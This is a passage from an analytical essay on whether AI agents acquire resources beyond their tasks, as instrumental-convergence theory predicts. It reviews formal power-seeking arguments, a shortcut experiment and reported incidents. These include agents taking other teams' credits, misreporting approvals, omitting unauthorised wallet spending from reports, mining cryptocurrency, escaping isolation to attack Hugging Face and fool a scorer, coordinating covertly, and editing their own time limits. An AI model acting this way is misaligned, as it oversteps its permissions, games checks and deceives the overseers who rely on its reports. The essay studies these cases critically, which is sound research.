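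Marks and colleagues reply that training tends to reuse what a model already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. Training may adapt an existing character, which already has ways of pursuing goals, more readily than it builds a new kind of agent. Their impression, which they did not test by measurement, was that their theory predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. They think the theory could become much less useful as training grows.

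They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. A simple mechanism that switches between characters might have a tendency that none of the characters has. For instance, if developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it could learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention, even though no character was trying to keep users engaged. Rewards for finishing difficult tasks might similarly favour acquisitive characters.

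The evidence so far fits a trained character that weakens in some areas better than one that is lost completely. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Pachocki says that OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were plainly outside their task. He attributes such failures to gaps in what training covered. When hard training does overcome restraint, it has rewarded agents for completing the task. That gives them a reason to take what the task needs, but much less reason to accumulate things afterwards.

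An obliging character can cause trouble even when it is intact. When researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated business and told it to maximise profits, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. It was doing what it had been asked to do, with too few limits on its methods. If a user asks such an assistant for as much of something as possible, it may behave much like Omohundro's robot.

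### What should happen if training is responsible

If training holds the drives back, they should vary more with how developers train a model than with how capable it is. Researchers could test this by training one base model in two ways that produce about the same skill, penalising overreach in only one, and then training a much larger model using the method that includes the penalty. The two small models should differ more in how much they acquire than the small and large models trained with that method, whereas the capability explanation implies the reverse.

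Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and says Astra was the first model to benefit from some important advances in alignment. If he is right, better training more than offset any dangers that came with greater ability. But this is a developer's overall judgment of its own products, and is not specifically about resource-seeking.

The drives should also return when developers remove the training that restrains them. Researchers can test this by comparing models at different stages of training. A base model with no post-training can play any character in its training text, so one that hoards servers may only be acting out a story about a scheming machine. It has also had no practice at completing long tasks. It would be more informative to test a model that has had all the reinforcement learning on long, hard tasks but none of the training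 on how an assistant should behave. If that model still took only what each task needed, assistant training would not be the reason the drives are absent.

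## Third explanation: the original argument was flawed

The drives may also be missing because an agent can be intelligent and have a goal without having them. Omohundro and Bostrom inferred what an agent would do from what would help it achieve its goals. Most of their critics accept that money, computing power and continued operation are useful for many purposes, but deny that we can infer much from this about how a capable system will behave.

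### The theorem most often cited for the drives

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supplied the formal result that writers on the subject usually cite. They used a model from reinforcement learning in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that earns as much reward as possible over time. Turner and colleagues asked what optimal policies have in common when the rewards differ.

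Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to outcome A, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose outcome B, C or D. The agent stays wherever it ends up, so if it is optimal and cares about the long run, it heads for the outcome with the highest reward. If the four rewards are independent random draws from the same distribution, each outcome has a one-in-four chance of being the best, so the agent goes right three times in four.

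The source of the random numbers doesn't matter much. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. A gets the 4 in six of them, and the agent goes right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by counting how many reassignments of the same rewards favour each choice. They proved that if one path's long-run outcomes include a copy of another's, at least as many reassignments favour the first path as favour the second.

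They define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward the best policy earns starting from state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't affect it, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, outcome A has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three draws.

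The theorem applies most directly to shutdown, which the model represents as a single state with no exit. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that are nothing like the game's real score.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues wrote that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources.

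Even an optimal agent sometimes does better with less power. In one example, one move leads directly to a choice between two outcomes, while another leads to a third outcome from which the agent can still reach the first two. The second move gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, because it keeps all three outcomes open. But when rewards are random, the best outcome is one of the first two in two cases out of three, and the first move then reaches it sooner.

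Trained systems are not optimal, and may not know about many of their options. Turner and colleagues describe an agent with an astronomical number of possible actions. It can go to a place with two outcomes that are easy to reach, or to a place with three outcomes, two of which can each be reached only by one particular action. An optimal agent has more power in the place with three outcomes, but an agent that hasn't found those two actions, and probably never will, has more power in the place with two.

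Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replied that the tendency doesn't require optimality. A decision procedure only needs to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it to a different outcome. For example, if the agent at the fork heads for the best outcome 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin to choose a path, it still goes right 70% of the time, so its mistakes weaken the tendency but don't remove it.

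The assumption about goals is harder to fix. Developers choose tasks and rewards because they want particular results, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If training makes an agent 90% likely to value A most, it will go left nine times in ten, even though 18 of the 24 reassignments still favour going right.

But training doesn't determine everything an agent values. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers an agent that can be shut down in a situation it never met in training. It shows that the reward for shutdown could be swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, without changing any reward the agent received in training. The swap can make the agent avoid shutdown, because it would collect the shutdown reward only once but the other reward repeatedly. So an agent that behaved well in training could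 still avoid shutdown later. How likely this is depends on which reward functions training tends to produce, which can't be determined by counting the possible ones.

### Whether counting goals can predict behaviour

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the inference from what most possible goals favour to what a given agent will do. He gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most reassignments of his values would favour a crime. But his good behaviour isn't luck, because his upbringing didn't assign these values at random.

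The count also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can enter and count sheep but never leave. Outcome A at the fork could then become six outcomes that differ only in which sheep the agent counts. With nine outcomes in total and random rewards, the agent would now go left two times in three. If this prediction is sound, developers could prevent agents from causing harm just by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would value the six nearly identical outcomes alike, the number of outcomes on a path is a poor guide to whether agents will take it.

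Defenders of the original argument can answer that training sometimes produces goals nobody wanted. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys themselves. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that the agents in many such cases were very simple, and that language models understand instructions far better. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

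A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent during a hard task. Models can understand a rule and still break it, as OpenAI's agent did when it published a result outside its sandbox. Thorstad's reply does make it less likely that a capable model would misunderstand its goal as badly as the key collector did.

### Useful to have, worth pursuing

Bostrom argued that because certain things are useful for a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), finds it plausible that some items on Bostrom's list are useful in this way, but denies that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether something is worth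 pursuing depends on the time and resources it takes, the chance of failure and what else the agent could be doing. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail at that goal if it stopped to gather resources.

Some people told Gallow that these costs would be small for a superintelligence. He replied that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs small already assumes something about the agent's goals. His reply doesn't seem to work for at least one kind of cost, which is time. An agent that can rent a server in a minute spends less time than one that needs three hours, and saving time helps with any goal with a deadline.

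An agent's other goals can give it further reason not to pursue something useful. Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that arguments that AI could cause human extinction require agents to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which is a much stronger claim than that they will sometimes pursue power. An agent that kept a few spare servers would support the original prediction about drives, but its pursuit of power would be nowhere near catastrophic.

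To show that agents will pursue what is useful to them, a defender of the original argument needs some process that gives agents the relevant goals and preserves them. Ngo and colleagues argue that training could preserve them. A system with broad goals that conflict with human interests would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise anything else, and so earn high rewards. Training would then reinforce the goals behind that behaviour. Ngo and colleagues still need a separate argument that systems will develop such goals.

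### The biases that random goals do produce

Gallow then supposes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He assumes that no possible world is expected to satisfy the agent better than any other, that high and low values are equally likely, and that how much the agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes another. He proves that in any one-off decision, including whether to gather resources or leave them alone, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two options.

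Some biases do appear when there are more than two options or when one choice leads to others. One bias favors options that leave less to chance. If the values of different worlds follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected value of an option has a standard deviation of σ√(Σp²), where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds it might bring about. This is σ if the outcome is certain, and about 0.71σ if two outcomes are equally likely. An option with a larger standard deviation is more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration, three options with different standard deviations have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen.

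Random desires also tend to favour options that allow more choices later, as at Turner's fork. The same reasoning favours keeping one's present desires. Suppose new desires would make the agent choose outcome a, while its present desires would let it choose between a and b. Keeping its present desires gives it the better of two possibilities instead of just one. If the values of all three possibilities are independent random draws, keeping them is better two times in three. This is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds random desires to favour, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

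Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources. An agent can't easily predict what it will do once it is more intelligent, so the preference for leaving less to chance may count against self-improvement. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI systems would often have reason to avoid improving themselves. A preference for more choices also isn't the same as a preference for staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent choosing between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If the agent survives the round, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because most of its possible plans begin with playing a round.

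Even with these biases, any particular action may still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will choose either.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if any goal requires an agent to keep operating for some time, shutting the agent down sooner makes that goal harder to achieve. This follows from the goal itself, so Gallow's doubts about how to draw goals at random don't affect the argument. But the paper concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to make a prediction. The argument is also only about staying in operation, so it gives no direct reason to expect an agent to gather spare servers.

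### When power-seeking becomes predictable

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) answers Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He thinks the original idea contains some truth, and tries to prove it without Turner's assumptions about rewards and environments. He measures an agent's power by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that it cares which outcome occurs, and that no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, but little else about its utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the usual argument that capable agents must maximise expected utility.

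If one position offers every lottery that another does and some others, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position also extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes. An agent can give whichever one it likes a 50% chance, with the other two equally likely, and extra resources would raise the 50% to 80%. Any agent that cares which outcome occurs would do better with the resources, and some would take considerable risks to get them. If only one outcome has any value to the agent, it should accept up to a 37.5% chance that the attempt fails and leaves it with nothing, because a 62.5% chance of success times 80% equals the 50% it already has. If two of the outcomes are equally good and the third is worthless, it should accept at most about a 17% chance of failure.

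Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can extend an agent's options in roughly this way. This partly fills Gallow's gap, since it shows when something useful is also worth giving something up or taking a risk to obtain. But Tarsney acknowledges that real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others, so the conditions for his results will rarely hold exactly.

He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. For example, suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25% and leave the rest at about 8% each. An agent that wants only to avoid a single disaster prefers the first position, because it can rule the disaster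 out, while an agent that wants only a single outcome prefers the second, which gives that outcome a 25% chance instead of 11%.

Tarsney argues that power-seeking becomes much more predictable if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would serve almost any goal, though an agent might still decline to seek it if its other prospects were already very good or the attempt required too much sacrifice. In a crowded world like the present one, even the most powerful people can't hope for such control, and seeking power carries great risks. His account therefore gives little reason to expect today's agents to seek power.

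Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he allows that they might predictably dislike seeking power. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce anyone else's. For example, if everyone in a group of friends will accept any pizza toppings the others suggest, each has absolute power over the pizza. But he thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should cause great concern, so Gallow's distinction between "more likely" and "likely" is only limited reassurance.

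### Useful compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions an earlier step in the argument, the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. On a natural view, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this definition is incomplete without a baseline for comparison.

Sharadin judges whether an action promotes a goal by comparing it with a specific alternative, because two other baselines fail. The first is doing nothing. If a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing clearly promotes the applicant's goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. The second baseline is not performing the action. Suppose an email to either the head of department or the dean would guarantee the job, and an applicant who didn't write to one would write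 to the other. Writing to the head of department guarantees success but doesn't make it more likely, because the applicant would otherwise have written to the dean.

Suppose the agent with 40,000 invoices has a 95% chance of meeting its deadline if it starts work at once, 90% if it first rents a second server, and none if it does nothing. Renting the server promotes its goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with starting work. The claim that resources promote almost any goal is therefore incomplete without a stated alternative. Sharadin argues that neither this account of promotion nor its main rival supports Bostrom's worrying conclusion.

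Bostrom could reply that the relevant alternatives are all the other things the agent could do. His agent with 32 paperclips already takes these into account, since it keeps counting only while nothing else would serve its goal better. Acquiring resources could well be the best option left for an agent that has finished its work but still wants to be more certain of success, though it often won't be for an agent that still has work to do. Sharadin's objection is therefore stronger against a claim about almost all goals than against one about particular agents in particular situations.

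### No general rise

If the critics are right, greater ability should not by itself make these behaviours more common. A more capable agent is better at getting what it wants, but whether it acquires servers depends on what it wants and its other options. Agents might still acquire a great deal when a goal or reward calls for it, but the amount should vary with the goal, and agents with very different goals should show no common pattern.

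The critics disagree about what to expect from future systems. Thorstad's argument suggests that misunderstandings of goals should become rarer as models learn more, while Gallow thinks the question needs careful study of what AI systems want. Tarsney's account implies that a long record of restraint would be weak evidence about an agent that could realistically gain control of nearly everything. His view is therefore partly compatible with the idea that today's systems are too weak to show the drives.

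A flat trend could also mean that assistant training is holding the drives back. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test several agents without assistant training. Some would have open-ended goals, such as earning as much as possible, and others would have goals they could complete. If only the agents with open-ended goals acquired surplus resources, the general argument would look doubtful, though people would still have good reason to worry about those agents. If all of the agents acquired a surplus whenever doing so was easy and useful, Omohundro's prediction would look much stronger.

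## Do agents acquire money, compute or access beyond what the task needs?

AI agents sometimes take money, computing power or access that nobody gave them. In most documented cases, they used what they took for the task they were doing. The possible exceptions are hard to interpret, and the most important one comes from a large incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

### An experiment with shortcuts

The main controlled evidence is an experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, in which ten models from seven developers were tested on seven tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In two tasks, the shortcut gave the agent extra resources, either credits from another team's cloud budget or another account's larger computing quota. In a third, the agent could move funds into a restricted reserve so that an audit would pass. In three others, the shortcut interfered with a control,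 such as one due to shut down the agent's machine. In the last, the agent could leave hidden notes for future sessions.

Each task had eight versions, and each model ran every version three times, for 1,680 runs in all. In the baseline version, the policy forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked. In six others, someone was watching the agent, the policy was vague, the stakes were critical, the policy allowed the shortcut, the shortcut was allowed but useless, or the official procedure could not finish the job. The eighth added existential language to the critical stakes. A program then checked the files and services to see what the agent had done, rather than relying on the agent's own account.

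Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. In the baseline version, they took it in four of 210 runs. With the same number of runs in each version, the count rose to 37 when the official procedure could not finish the job, an increase of 15.7 percentage points, and to 14 when the policy was vague. Telling agents how much depended on the result made no visible difference, with a count of four under critical stakes and three under the existential language.

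When the policy allowed the shortcut, agents took it 17 times if it was useful and once if it wasn't. This is good evidence that agents often took the shortcut because it was useful, not just out of habit. These 18 cases, out of 86 in total, broke no rule. Where the policy clearly forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, agents took it in 17 of 840 runs, about 2%. Even when the official procedure was blocked, they didn't take the shortcut in more than four runs out of five, and usually didn't complete the job.

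The cases were also concentrated in a few models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and these two Google models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models took a shortcut in 2.2% of their runs overall, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. Three of the seven tasks (the cloud budget, a software deployment during maintenance and the machine due for shutdown) accounted for 73 cases.

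If nearly all capable systems shared this drive, we would expect the behavior to be spread more evenly across models. It also doesn't clearly track ability, since Google's lighter Flash model took shortcuts about as often as Pro. Differences in training are a more plausible explanation, but ten models are too few to establish it.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut, but each met a blocked procedure only 21 times. A model that took the shortcut in one blocked run out of ten would still have about an 11% chance of showing none in 21 runs. The result rules out a strong tendency in these conditions, but not a weak one.

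### Were the agents after more than they needed?

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded whether an agent took the shortcut, but did not score how much it took beyond what the task required. Their records of individual runs give some idea of the amount. In one blocked run of the budget task, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cut its own team's spending as far as the rules allowed, was still 500 credits short, and moved exactly 500 credits from another team. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete.

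A more suggestive case is a run with a vague policy, in which Gemini 3 Flash finished with 580 credits against a projected shortfall of 80 and falsely told the user that the finance department had approved the transfer. The extra 500 credits are a surplus, but they could also be a safety margin or a round number chosen without much thought, and one run isn't enough to tell which.

In most runs, the order of events suggests that the agent was trying to finish the job. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had other AI models review the 86 cases, and the review supported classifying 83 of them as shortcuts aimed at the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official procedure first, which an agent that wanted credits for their own sake would have less reason to do.

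A small follow-up supports the same conclusion. The researchers reran the three tasks with the most cases on the two Gemini models, again blocking the official procedure, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles cut this to four of 18, as did stating the specific rule in the prompt. Letting the agents complete the task by filing an official form to report that they were stuck also cut it to four, and 14 of those 18 runs ended with an accepted report. So most of these agents seem to have been aiming for an acceptable way to finish, which a form could provide as well as another team's credits could. The numbers are small, and Flash responded much less reliably than Pro.

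However, the experiment gave agents little reason to build up reserves. Each run was limited to 30 minutes of working time and 160 messages, and the agent had no later job in which to use what it saved. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether agents would accumulate resources over weeks, although it is a good test of whether they break rules when doing so helps.

Some agents may also have behaved well because they recognised a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents clearly remarked on this in only 11 of the 1,680 records, though an agent could notice a test without writing it down. Ten of those 11 runs involved no shortcut.

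In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (March 2026), Hopman, Elstner and colleagues tested for a stricter kind of behaviour, in which agents covertly pursue goals from outside their task. Their realistic scenarios covered self-preservation, resource acquisition and the protection of an agent's goals. According to a summary by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, this behaviour was rare in realistic conditions but very sensitive to short passages in the prompt that encouraged agency. The two studies count different things, so their rates can't be compared. But the predicted drive is supposed to appear without anyone asking for it, and a tendency that depends heavily on a passage in the prompt doesn't fit that requirement well.

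### Money spent on the job

An incident at OpenAI on 26 June 2026 resembles the budget task. An internal research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and had to run it on a test version of the Ethereum network. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model had no tokens to pay the network's fees and no permission to spend any. After failing to get free tokens, it paid the fees from someone else's wallet. The tokens had little real-world value, and nothing in the account suggests that the model took more than it needed for the fees or kept any tokens for later.

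The model had considered whether it was allowed to use the wallet, and decided that this was acceptable because the tokens had no cash value. It then left the spending out of its final report. This is a serious failure of honesty and of respect for other people's property, but the model didn't acquire more than the task needed.

OpenAI found the incident on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs. It had gone unnoticed for three months, even at the company that trained the model, because a report omitted an expense. The shortage of reports about agents hoarding money would therefore be stronger evidence that they rarely do so if someone were checking every run.

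A programmer described a more ordinary case in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. The programmer had divided a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. When one session reached the subscription limit, it continued on a pay-per-use account and ran up about $453 in a day. The month's bill came to $812.47, although the programmer had set a limit of $600. The agent acquired extra computing power and used it on the assigned job, much as the invoice agent rents a second server to meet its deadline.

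### Mining at Alibaba

The clearest case of an agent acquiring more than its task needed comes from a less capable model. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an agent called ROME, describes how Alibaba's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers where a team at the company was training the agent with reinforcement learning. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the traffic kept returning and always coincided with particular training episodes in which the agent was running code.

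The agent diverted some of the processors provided for its training to mining cryptocurrency. It also opened a channel for remote access from an outside machine, which the team considered the most striking instance. The tasks neither requested nor required either action. The team does not mention any proceeds from the mining or anyone who would have received them, so it is unclear whether the agent gained anything it could keep.

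It is unclear why the agent mined the coins. Omohundro's explanation would be that money helps with almost any goal, but these coins could not raise the agent's score, and it would ordinarily lose them when the training episode ended. The agent might still have mined them if it had goals that extended beyond the episode. It might equally have reproduced a pattern from its training data, which probably includes a lot of text about mining on idle processors.

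The Alibaba team called the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase leaves unclear whether the mining served a goal, as instrumental behaviour does, or was a side effect that served none. It would help to know whether the agent ever checked on what it had mined, and whether it stopped when mining could earn nothing.

The finished ROME model solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, and 24.7% of those in a harder test of command-line work. If its mining came from far-sighted planning, stronger models should mine more often. But the 2026 incidents with much stronger models mostly involved trying to complete a task, which makes it somewhat more likely that the mining came from a quirk of ROME's training.

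### The July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses, without many of the safeguards used in its public products. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of the activity, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

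The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

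The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, according to investigators quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They had already found a way to produce answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to also check how they had got each one and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer.

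Some of the access that agents acquired outlasted their tasks. OpenAI states in its technical report that responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access material left over from the earlier activity and used it to become administrators again. This shows that access acquired by one agent can help later agents, whether or not the first agent intended it. It is less clear whether any agent was deliberately saving access for later use, since accounts may also remain simply because a run ended without cleaning up.

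The scale of the incident can also make such behavior look more common among agents than it is. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in the experiment described above, yet its successor was among the models that broke into another company a few weeks or months later. The number of agents may explain part of the difference. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, some with budgets large enough to run for days. If one agent in a thousand would set up an illicit message board on its own, about 20 out of 20,000 would do so.

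Once the board existed, the agents no longer acted independently. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the attack quickly joined in. So probably only a few of the 700 participants discovered for themselves that access is useful, and the rest imitated them or were recruited.

The cases so far compare as follows on the four tests for a convergent drive.

| Case | Unrequested? | More than the task needed? | Taken because useful? | Seen across different goals? |
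|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts in the experiment | Yes | Rarely, on the available records | Largely | Yes, but mostly three tasks and two models |
| Test-cryptocurrency wallet | Yes | No | Probably | Single case |
| Paid computing for image analysis | Apparently | No | Probably | Single case |
| Mining by ROME | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Several runs of one model |
| July agents working on their own tasks | Yes, by people | Mostly no | Probably | One test, two models |

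### Agents that left their own tasks

Some of the July agents do not fit in the last row. OpenAI reports that they stopped reasoning about what would help with their own task and began pursuing things that might help the group, including access, information and login credentials. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Their behavior is the closest in any of these incidents to what Omohundro and Bostrom described, because they were collecting general-purpose resources without a particular use of their own in mind.

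This was arguably a convergent drive. No person had asked for it, and the test's instructions allowed only one specified way of solving each task. An agent that gathers credentials for others is acquiring something its own task doesn't need. Another agent noted that "our task doesn't benefit" from a piece of work, but that the group might find a generally useful method through it. Some agents also arranged for information to reach the group after their own runs had ended, which an agent whose only goal was to pass its own task would have no reason to do.

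The agents also gathered credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform, cloud accounts and code repositories, according to OpenAI. That seems like a lot for agents trying to find out how a test was scored. But an agent that doesn't know where to find information will search many places, so the breadth of the search doesn't prove that the agents wanted the access for its own sake.

The first objection is that other agents, not people, had requested the work. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that handed out assignments to hundreds of others. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. An agent trained this way may have treated a message on the board much like a user's instruction.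 OpenAI gives the example of an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" on the board.

For most participants, the behaviour looks like misplaced obedience. That doesn't explain the agents that started the work or gave the orders. Obedience seems an odd explanation for a whole organisation's conduct if nobody outside it gave any instructions.

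Gathering credentials for other agents went beyond what any single agent's task needed, but it was part of the job if the group's tasks are counted together. All of the agents believed they faced the same scorer, so a general way of fooling it would have helped every one of them.

Self-interest could explain the cooperation, at least in a simple model. Suppose an agent cares only about passing its own task, and has a chance *q* of passing alone and *r* if it works with the group. It should join whenever *r* is greater than *q*. If its task is impossible to pass alone, *q* is zero, so even a 1% chance that the group will find a trick is reason enough to join. Nearly all of the tasks under discussion came from the unsolved set, which fits this explanation.

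But the model fails for the agents that gave up their own prospects. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs so that the others would get the information. An agent that ends its own run this way can't benefit from the result, so *r* is zero too. Other agents recruited volunteers, looking for agents with little of their budget left. They told at least one candidate that it had nothing to lose, because it had already seen an answer and the scorer would penalize it for that.

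The agents' written reasoning contains two motives for this sacrifice. They may have adopted a larger goal, the success of the group, and gathered whatever served it. Wijk and colleagues also mention a simpler motive, a general inclination to help peers. In that case, the agents would have gathered credentials for any peer that asked, even if the credentials were of little use, and their behavior would reflect a character trait rather than a convergent drive. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran a comparison in which their shortcuts were useless, but nobody did the same for access.

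There is least evidence on whether agents with very different goals would do the same. The 1,200 agents had different tasks, but all of them were trying to pass the same test. About 95% ran on one model, and the rest ran on another from the same company. Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part.

Agents with quite different jobs have sought unauthorised access on other occasions. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent that could not reach the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet tried to get onto the internet. A few days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking other agents for it. Grigera Naón mentions a September report by the nonprofit Transluce, which found that OpenAI agents had tried to break into public databases and an Australian government website to complete basic research tasks. These tasks have little in common,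 so there is some convergence here, but the agents converged on getting past obstacles to their current tasks. None of them set out to collect access for their own future use.

The agents that left their tasks therefore come closer to the predicted drive than anything in the experiment, and they are a reason to take the prediction more seriously than one could have a year earlier. They still fall short of it, because most of them had a request to follow and a shared test to pass, and their developer had trained them to persist and cooperate. These conditions explain most of what happened without a general tendency to accumulate resources.

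The scorer never checked how agents had found their answers, but the agents didn't know that. OpenAI could largely settle the question by repeating the test with similar agents in a sealed copy of the environment and giving them convincing proof at the start that the scorer doesn't check. Breaking into anything further would then not help any of them pass. If they submitted their answers and left the credentials alone, they had wanted access only for the test. If they kept collecting credentials and storing them for later, and groups of agents processing invoices or translating manuals did so too, they would be acquiring resources in the way Omohundro predicted.

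## Are changes to time limits, rewards and sandboxes early signs of the drives?

An agent can also gain an advantage by changing the conditions of its task, for example by giving itself more time, altering the program that scores its work, or leaving its sandbox. These changes need not bring in money or computers, but they resemble the behavior of Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot, which would try to get past any barrier around its code.

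### A time limit in 2024

The best-known early case involves the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI and academic researchers built to automate machine learning research. The system proposed ideas, wrote and ran code to test them, and turned the results into hundreds of papers in about a week. Its developers limited each run of its code to two hours. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising cases, reports that when one experiment ran out of time, the system changed the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster. In another run, it made a script relaunch itself, and the script kept restarting until it crashed.

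The extra time was a resource that nobody had granted the system. Perhaps the system treated the limit as an obstacle to its goal and removed it. Dharna and colleagues lean toward this reading, concluding that capable optimizers treat guardrails "not as rules but as just another part of the environment". If so, the edit was a small example of a predicted drive, and a more capable system with the same disposition might also treat budgets and supervisors as obstacles to remove.

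Alternatively, the system may have applied a common programming fix without any wider aim. Programmers often raise a time limit when a job runs out of time, and language models are trained on a lot of programmers' code, so doubling the limit looks like a routine adjustment. The script that relaunched itself gained the system nothing, which also suggests clumsy coding more than a plan.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Nim once made 16 signs in a row, which amounted to repeated demands for an orange. Nim had probably learned to keep signing until the food arrived. The researchers liken this to reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. They argue that a striking anecdote proves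 little unless researchers count how often the behaviour occurs, compare it with a control condition and test a more mundane explanation, none of which was done in the AI Scientist case.

### Models that alter their own scoring

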